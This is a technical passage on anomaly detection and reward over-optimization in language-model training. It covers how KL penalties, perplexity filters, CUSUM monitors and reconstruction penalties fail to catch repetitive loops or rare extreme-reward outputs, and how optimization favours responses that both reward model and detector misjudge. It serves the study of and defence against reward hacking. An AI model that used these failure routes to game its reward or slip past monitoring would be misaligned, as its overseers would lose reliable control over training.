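The choice of statistic is also arbitrary, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In the Gaussian example, the centre is atypical when judged by its distance from zero, but typical when judged by the average of its coordinates. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has a squared distance from the centre of exactly 3,072, so $\hat\epsilon$ is zero, the most typical value possible. But its coordinates average 1, which is 55 standard deviations from the expected average of zero. As an image, this point is a single flat shade, a degenerate output that the typicality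 test would pass.

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar conflict in trained models. Besides their likelihood test, they tried one that converts each image into the flow's noise and measures how far the noise lies from the typical shell. With Glow trained on images of clothing, this test flagged 96% of the pairs of letters, compared with 8% for the likelihood test. But it flagged no batches of digits at any of the three batch sizes, while the likelihood test flagged every batch of 10 or more.

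### The misestimation objection

Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as the reason likelihood fails on images. They find it implausible that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would ever produce images of house numbers, so they attribute the high likelihood the trained model assigns to them to an error in the model.

The error can be too small to notice by other measures. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 possible anomalies. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the anomalies gives each of them $10^{-6}$ and leaves each normal image with $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every anomaly then has a higher likelihood than every normal image, although the log-likelihood of normal data has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 possible anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the model would generate an anomaly about once in 10,000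 samples. This could explain why models of photographs don't seem to generate house numbers, if there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

Developers can't easily check for such errors. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that the entropy of the true distribution is unknown, so a good likelihood on held-out data doesn't show how far the model is from that distribution.

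The success of the typicality test doesn't settle the dispute, because a two-sided test will catch anomalies with very high likelihoods whether or not the model is at fault. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues against treating the failures as clear evidence of a faulty model, because a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce them. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so this mainly shows that the failures aren't specific to deep networks.

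Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test their assumption that the two kinds of image never overlap. If the images overlap, perfect detection is impossible, and a model that fits the data less well can be a better detector. They demonstrated the second point by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution and partially training a second Glow on its samples. The second model fitted those samples less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first.

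### Reversing a density ranking

Even a perfect density depends on how the data is recorded. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, rewriting the inputs in another form without losing information shouldn't change which ones count as anomalies. Density-based detectors violate this principle. For an invertible rewriting $z = f(x)$ of a single measurement, the change-of-variables formula becomes

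$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

If $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, the density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so a detector that flags low density would score 0.1 as more abnormal. If we record $z = x^4$ instead, the density becomes $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$, which is 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 50 at $x = 0.1$. This reverses the order of every pair of values, although we can still recover $x$ from $z$. If we record $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any two values.

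Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive everywhere, changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Fixing the distribution in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

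The effect can arise without deliberate rewriting. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black spread over a colour cube with sides of 10 units, while rare white pixels fall in a cube with sides of one unit. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume, so the white pixels can be about 1,000 times rarer and still have the same density. A viewer would notice the white specks immediately, but the detector classifies them as normal.

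According to the machine-learning group TransferLab, ICLR 2020 reviewers rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Engineers who choose pixels or learned features usually have reasons to think that distances in that representation are meaningful. But this supports the narrower conclusion that a density detector relies on the assumptions behind that choice.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection. A density of zero stays zero under any such rewriting, so anomalies that the true distribution can't produce would always rank last. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. But if the noise is faint, an image far from every photograph would still have an extremely low density, so this kind of overlap alone can't explain the high likelihood of house numbers.

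Text is discrete, so the formula above doesn't apply to it, but the level of detail at which a model describes the data has a similar effect. Li and colleagues describe a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breeds makes the average dog breed 100 times less probable than the average cat breed, while a model of species gives dogs and cats the same probability. The appropriate model depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

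### Why no score works against every anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies even when the detector knows the normal distribution exactly. For any score that gives the same value to many different inputs, there is another distribution that produces each value exactly as often as normal data does, but from a different mix of inputs. Every threshold then flags the same share of both distributions, so the AUROC is 0.5.

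Every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian can be moved onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The log densities don't change, so neither likelihood nor the typicality test detects the move. In 3,072 dimensions, the same move turns every noisy sample into an image of one flat shade. A reward penalty based on either score would, on average, be the same for these flat images as for normal ones.

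The proof means that a guarantee has to specify which anomalies it covers. A detector may still be useful, since the anomalies the proof constructs may never occur in practice. The ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$ makes the choice of anomalies explicit by including a distribution for them. It also doesn't depend on how the data is represented, because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore regard likelihood ratios as a principled method and not merely a repair. But $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ still has to be chosen, and the ratio may work badly if the real anomalies differ from that distribution.

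### Detectors that answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers. These detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure of its label, or whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training data. Neither directly tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Detecting dogs by the Mahalanobis distance between features gave an AUROC of 0.537. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had a similar problem. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs, four measures of uncertainty also accepted at least 95% of pairs from a data set based on image captions.

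They object that a generative model's $p(x)$ doesn't determine the probability that $x$ is an anomaly. Suppose the normal data follow $N(0,1)$ and the anomalies follow $N(2,1)$. A perfect model of the normal data has an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model, centred on −1, reaches 0.919 because it gives less density to the side where the anomalies lie. Moving the centre further left raises the AUROC towards a limit of 0.921, even though the fit keeps getting worse.

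The same conflict appeared in trained models. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to image features and deliberately made its covariance less accurate, which steadily improved the detection of unfamiliar objects. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with the best likelihoods were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting pictures of textures, which it often reconstructed accurately without having trained on them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. These experiments show that a better model of normal data needn't be a better detector, but not that improving the model usually harms detection.

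A classifier with an extra category for "anything else" would test for anomalies directly, but it would be reliable only if the training examples for that category resembled the anomalies it later encountered. Li and colleagues trained one with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognized bottles and cans as abnormal but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

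### Keeping more than one statistic

If no single statistic is enough, a detector can combine several. The method of Morningstar and colleagues, called DoSE, computes statistics $T_1(x), \dots, T_K(x)$ from a trained model and estimates how often each value occurs in the training data. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k\big(T_k(x)\big)$$

where $q_k$ is the estimated density of the $k$th statistic. An input scores high if any of its statistics is sufficiently unusual, even when the likelihood looks normal. Adding the average coordinate as a statistic, for instance, would expose the flat image that passed the typicality test. The method works on single inputs, but someone has to choose the statistics, and the sum treats them as independent. DoSE also has a version that models them jointly.

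Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the statistics from inside the model. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables by combining simple distributions through sums and products. Each intermediate node gives a likelihood for some subset of the variables, and the last node gives the likelihood of the whole input. Their detector keeps a list $L(x)$ of node likelihoods and compares its average over a batch of $T$ inputs with the average $\mu_P$ expected under the model:

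$$\hat d = \left\|\mu_P - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t)\right\|$$

The table shows their results on five tabular data sets, with thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms.

| Batch size | Anomalous batches flagged, node list | Anomalous batches flagged, typicality | False alarms, node list | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
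| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

The list helps greatly with batches of 10 or more, but on single inputs the detector performs close to chance. Larger batches also expose small errors in the model, so normal data begins to look abnormal. On full-resolution MNIST digits, the node list raised false alarms on 82.3% of normal batches of 1,000. Adding more statistics doesn't always help. In a separate comparison, extending the list from 118 to 261 likelihoods reduced detection from 91.8% to 80.7% for batches of 100.

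The longer list doesn't remove the blind spot. Bhumika K and colleagues acknowledge that two different distributions can have the same average for every likelihood on the list, and the distance between them is then zero.

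## Repetitive text, token probability and the KL penalty

Repetitive text is a language model's nearest equivalent of a single-colour image, since each further copy of a sentence is easy to predict. This affects reward models because the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against reward hacking, depends on token probabilities.

### How a loop sustains itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) described degenerate text from GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. When they used beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they instead drew each token at random according to its probability, the text was incoherent and less probable than human writing. They also found that almost any phrase, even a randomly chosen one, became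 more probable each time it was repeated.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating sentences up to 100 times and feeding them to a model with 750 million parameters. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than they had the first time. This was true even of sentences made of random tokens, although ordinary sentences gained probability faster.

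To see how repetition affects the average loss, suppose a five-token phrase is repeated, and each token has a probability of 0.10 in the first copy, 0.50 in the second, 0.80 in the third, 0.95 in the fourth and 0.99 from then on. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

| Copies so far | Loss of the latest copy (nats) | Average loss per token | Perplexity |
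|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.51 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The hundred copies have a total loss of about 21 nats, whereas an ordinary text of the same length, with a loss of 2.30 on every token, would total about 1,150.

### Repetition in current models

Models that write out long chains of reasoning still fall into loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from a mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Sampling with more randomness made loops much rarer.

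Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step has a probability of 70% and going back to an earlier step has 30%. A model that can't tell the correct step from four others spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%, so going back becomes the most probable choice. In a synthetic task, they made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. This barely affected the start of a text, but once the model had begun to loop, the probability of continuing the loop rose towards one.

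Even a perfect model of human text might assign high probability to a loop continuing, because a document that has repeated a sentence ten times will probably repeat it again. Researchers still disagree about whether loops come mainly from repetition in the training text or from the trained network, according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026).

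In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the typical token in a passage had a probability of about 0.9975 in the model with the weakest effect and above 0.9999999 in the one with the strongest. Many systems use top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens. With the usual threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one left, so the model can't leave a loop in which every token is that probable. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked in this way through the last ten copies measured.

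Larger models can loop too. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long task in Chinese, although ten attempts are too few to estimate a rate.

### What a perplexity filter lets through

Developers often use perplexity to remove bad documents from training data. For example, the filter for scanned documents in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) discards those whose perplexity is above a threshold. This removes garbled text but can't remove text that repeats in a loop, because its perplexity is too low. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating a whole text two, three or four times lowered its perplexity significantly.

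The size of the effect depends on the model that computes the perplexity. The Lucie filter uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four. Its predictions don't depend on whether a whole sentence has appeared before, so the tenth copy has the same loss as the second. A loop still passes if the sentence consists of common phrases. The pipeline in *BhashaKritika* (2025), which prepares text in Indian languages, also sets an upper limit on perplexity under a 5-gram model, but it checks for repetitive text separately.

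A two-sided threshold, like the one in the typicality test, would also reject text with unusually low perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues similarly proposed that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text. If normal documents have an average loss between 1.5 and 3.5, the two-sided threshold rejects the invented loop by its third copy.

However, averaging can hide a loop. If 700 ordinary tokens with a loss of 2.30 each are followed by 60 copies of the five-token phrase, the average loss is 1.63, which is within the normal range. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the loop, but it would also flag legitimate repetition in tables, song lyrics and computer code. Chen and Wang found a similar problem with two sampling methods that penalize repetition. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the share of requests the models completed fell from above 90% to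 about 10%.

The lower limit also has to be set using normal text. Some monitors instead compare each token's log-probability with the average the model expects at that position. In a confident loop, both values are close to zero, so the monitor may detect nothing, as *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains. In a test on artificial token sequences, *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such a monitor detected confident loops 42% of the time and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy sequences.

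A score that treats confidence as a sign of quality would rate repetitive loops above normal text. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared correct answers with incorrect ones, many of which had degenerated into repetition. In three settings, the longest run of above-average log-probability ranged from 7,096 to 7,811 tokens for incorrect answers and from 74 to 545 for correct ones.

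### The KL penalty

The KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models give to the same response. Let $\pi$ be the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $c$, the divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})}\right]$$

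Training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Developers usually apply the reward at the end of the response and spread the penalty over its tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The numerator makes the KL penalty different from a penalty on low likelihood. A penalty of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid c)$ alone would be 21 nats for the invented loop and 1,150 for an ordinary text of the same length, so it would push the policy towards the loop. The KL penalty is zero for a policy that writes varied texts with the same probabilities as the reference, and 21 nats for a policy that always produces the loop.

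In experiments on visual and spatial reasoning, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without a KL penalty, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. But *DAPO* (2025), a training method for long reasoning, leaves the penalty out because the policy has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer.

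The KL penalty keeps hacking rare only if it was already rare in the reference model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a small divergence from the reference limits how much the probability of hacking can change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a case in which training without the penalty made hacks a smaller share of the answers that the grader accepted. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

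### When the reference expects the loop

In the invented example, the first four copies account for 16.4 of the 21.2 nats. The other 96 add only 4.8 nats because the reference gives their tokens a probability of 0.99. Stopping after the fourth copy would barely reduce the total, if at all. At most 0.01 of the probability remains for ending the response at that point, so ending it there would add at least 4.6 nats.

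The best possible policy under a KL penalty has a known form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to compare two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid c)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid c)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid c)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, only the proxy reward determines which one is more likely under the policy. A response that stops after four copies and one that runs to a limit of 500 tokens have nearly the same probability under the reference model. If the reward model scores longer responses even slightly higher, the KL penalty does little to prevent the longer loop.

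The KL penalty can therefore discourage a policy from entering a loop but has little effect once the loop has started. This is an inference from the formula and from Chen and Wang's measurements of the probability that models assign to continuing a loop. They did not train a policy under a KL penalty. The inference also assumes that the reference model would assign high probability to continuing the same loop, which is plausible early in training, when the policy and the reference are still nearly identical.

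### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can also fail on outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

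Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and depends only on the finished text. Then for any target, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct this policy, choose a constant $c$ and a large threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs add at least about $c$ to the average reward. If $\bar F(t)$ is their probability under the reference, the divergence is at most about

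$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy tail $-\log \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$.

Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and take $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them once in 100,000 responses. The average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

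The true reward need not improve at all. If $V$ is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that its average stays close to the reference policy's when the divergence is small, so almost all of the gain comes from the error. A user would rarely see an extreme output, and the other responses would be about as good as before training.

The construction fails when the tail is light. If the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero. For example, if both follow $N(0,1)$ under the reference, the best policy raises the average of each to $1/\beta$, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

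This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward $V$. In a counterexample, $V$ follows $N(0,1)$, and the error follows $N(0,4)$ when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for extreme proxy rewards then mostly selects large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because outputs with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The average true reward still stops growing.

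To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The evidence was less clear for random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

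These tests suggest that the heavy-tail failure was not a problem for those models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists, but not that training would find it. Since over-optimization also occurs with light-tailed reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are not independent in practice. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tail failure but not the problems caused by such dependence.

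### Chi-squared divergence over occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. They compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. They also replace the average log-ratio with the average ratio:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

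where $\mu$ is the occupancy measure, $s$ the situation and $a$ the action. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $\rho > 0$ under the reference policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound also requires that any output with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under the policy.

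The ratio penalizes rare outputs much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduced the KL divergence about 500-fold, but it raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million. This protection depends on the reward having a finite variance. If the tail were $t^{-1.5}$ instead, the chi-squared divergence of the same construction would also shrink to zero.

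Occupancy measures help most when small changes add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the reference policy's but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. With the best coefficient for each method, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave a true reward of −47,600, and the KL penalty on actions gave −73,400. The reference policy's true reward was −72,600.

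For a language model that answers a single prompt, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing responses, so only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, the median true reward, as judged by a larger reward model, was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs, so the evidence that chi-squared works better for language models is weak.

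Chi-squared regularization also does little to prevent a loop that is highly probable under the reference model. If the reference model gives every token in the loop a probability of 0.99999, a policy that always continues the loop raises the ratio of policy probability to reference probability by only 0.5% over 96 more copies of the five-token phrase.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

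Both divergences measure distance from the reference policy, but the reward model may also be reliable away from that policy. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead try to keep the policy's responses within the range covered by the reward model's training data. They train the reward model both to score the responses in its training set and to predict each next token in them. A token is supported if the model predicts it with a probability above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

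During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates the future reward from each token. The method sets this estimate to the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens and doesn't change it for supported ones. If a policy uses only supported tokens, its estimates are the same as in ordinary training, so the method, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point.

To test whether the proxy reward model is more reliable on supported responses, Dai and colleagues collected responses produced during training and paired each with a response from the initial model. They used a larger "gold" reward model to label the better response in each pair. The proxy reward model's rankings matched these labels in 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. But unsupported responses became more common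 as training progressed, so on average they came from a more heavily optimized policy, which could explain part of the difference.

In training runs with proxy models of three sizes, the method achieved the highest gold reward. It kept improving at KL distances where policies with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. All the main results use a gold model in place of human judges, whose preferences are less consistent.

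In practice, the method also needs a cut-off, because a neural network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A repetitive loop may pass any reasonable cut-off, since a network given several copies of a sentence will probably assign a high probability to another. Dai and colleagues did not report testing this. Even on supported responses, the proxy model disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of the pairs, so a policy can exploit the proxy's errors without using any unsupported tokens.

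## How optimization finds outputs that a penalty misses

A search for high penalized reward keeps responses with a high proxy reward and a low abnormality score. It therefore favours outputs that both the reward model and the detector misjudge, whereas cracks in parts on a production line arise independently of the detector that inspects them.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates randomly drawn anomalies from normal examples, so it can be high even when optimization finds the anomalies the detector misses. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses are bad and the reward model scores them above all the good ones. A detector scores 999 in every 1,000 bad responses above every normal response, and the penalty is large enough to rank those 999 below the good responses. It scores the remaining one below every normal response. The AUROC is 0.999, and a bad response escapes the penalty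 once in 100,000 samples. But with best-of-512 sampling, about 0.5% of prompts produce a bad response that the detector misses, and that response is then selected. Reinforcement learning can make it the usual answer, because training raises the probability of whatever earned a high reward.

A detector with a lower AUROC can be safer. If every bad response scored exactly at the 80th percentile of normal scores, the AUROC would be only 0.8, but there would be no unpenalized bad response for optimization to find. With a large enough penalty weight $\lambda$, most good responses would have a higher penalized reward than every bad one.

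Averages over different kinds of failure can mislead in the same way, because an optimizer can exploit a severe failure of just one kind. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacked responses covering 13 patterns of hacking, and found severe failures on particular patterns.

How well a score tracks quality also depends on how the responses were selected. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed and used disagreement between them as a sign that a response was unfamiliar. On ordinary responses, disagreement correlated with quality, as judged by a larger model, at only −0.05. On responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models, the correlation was −0.70. The score looked better there because the policy was trained toward responses on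 which the models disagreed. Penalizing disagreement would instead push a policy toward bad responses that both models score highly, and neither correlation covers those responses.

### Free movement along a subspace

A linear example shows exactly what a reconstruction penalty restrains. Describe each response by a vector $h$, and suppose normal responses lie near a flat subspace $S$ through the origin. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the squared distance from $S$, which is the squared reconstruction error of PCA. Split $h$ into a part $p$ inside the subspace and a part $q$ perpendicular to it. If the proxy reward is $w \cdot h$ and we split $w$ in the same way, then

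$$r_{\mathrm{pen}} = w_S \cdot p \;+\; w_\perp \cdot q \;-\; \lambda\|q\|^2$$

Setting the gradient with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$q^* = \frac{w_\perp}{2\lambda}$$

so doubling $\lambda$ halves the distance that the optimizer moves off the subspace. But $\lambda$ doesn't affect the term with $p$. Unless $w_S$ is zero, moving along it increases the penalized reward without limit. PCA's zero error far from the data, which a chance anomaly might never reach, now lies in the direction the optimizer is pushed.

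Let $t$ be the position along $w_S$, scaled so that the proxy reward is $t$, and let the true reward be $t - 0.1t^2$. For instance, $t$ might measure how much detail an answer contains. More detail helps up to a point, but too much makes the answer unusable.

| $t$ | Proxy reward | Penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −200 |

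The true reward peaks at $t = 5$. The proxy ranks any two responses below that point correctly, so annotators who compared only such responses would not notice any error. At $t = 50$, the proxy is ten times its value at $t = 5$, the penalty is still zero, and the true reward is −200.

A second penalty of $\mu t^2$ would stop the movement at $t = 1/(2\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.1$, it stops at $t = 5$, the best possible point, but with $\mu = 0.01$ it continues to $t = 50$. Choosing $\mu$ well requires knowing roughly where the true reward starts to fall, and normal data doesn't contain that information.

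Real systems give an optimizer less freedom. A language model can't set its hidden state to an arbitrary vector, because it has to write text that produces that state. A nonlinear autoencoder may also reconstruct badly far from its training data. The derivation shows only that the penalty sets no limit along the subspace, so any limit has to come from something else.

### How far sampling can reach

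The KL divergence from the reference policy gives a rough measure of how far optimization has moved. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of reference responses with a lower proxy reward than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If no two responses tie, the divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

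$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives about 1.2 nats for $N = 8$ and 5.2 for $N = 512$. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is too high when the same response can turn up repeatedly. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is.

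Best-of-N also cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of $N$, because it can return a response only if that response appears among the $N$ samples. A trained policy does not have this limit.

In the example, suppose $t$ follows $N(0,1)$ under the reference policy. If training shifts the mean to $m$ without changing the variance, the policy diverges from the reference by $m^2/2$ nats, the smallest divergence that achieves this average proxy reward.

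| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Best of 8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Policy with mean 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Policy with mean 10 | 50 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Policy with mean 50 | 1,250 | 50 | −200.1 |

Up to $N = 512$, more sampling only improves the true reward, so a developer who tested the penalty this way would see no sign of a problem. Best-of-N would need around $10^{23}$ samples to reach an average of 10, where all the gain has disappeared. Good best-of-N results, including those for penalties on unusual hidden states, are therefore weak evidence about what happens under reinforcement learning.

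### How far training goes

Reported divergences for reinforcement learning from human feedback are often larger. In a test on generating text with positive sentiment, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) ran PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats per response. By the formula above, 12 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 440,000 samples. A divergence of 12 nats also allows a policy to always give a response that has a probability of six in a million under the reference model. Best-of-512 would return that response at most 0.3% of the time.

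In the Gaussian example, a policy limited to 12 nats could reach an average $t$ of at most 4.9, just short of the peak. The KL limit would prevent the failure, while the reconstruction penalty would stay at zero. Developers don't always set such a limit, and some report the divergence per token, which makes it look small. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 600 tokens reaches 12 nats.

The same divergence can produce different amounts of optimization, however. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites theoretical results that best-of-N comes close to the best KL-limited policy when rewards are bounded. In practice, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve responses and to over-optimize them. Some of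 that divergence may not affect the reward.

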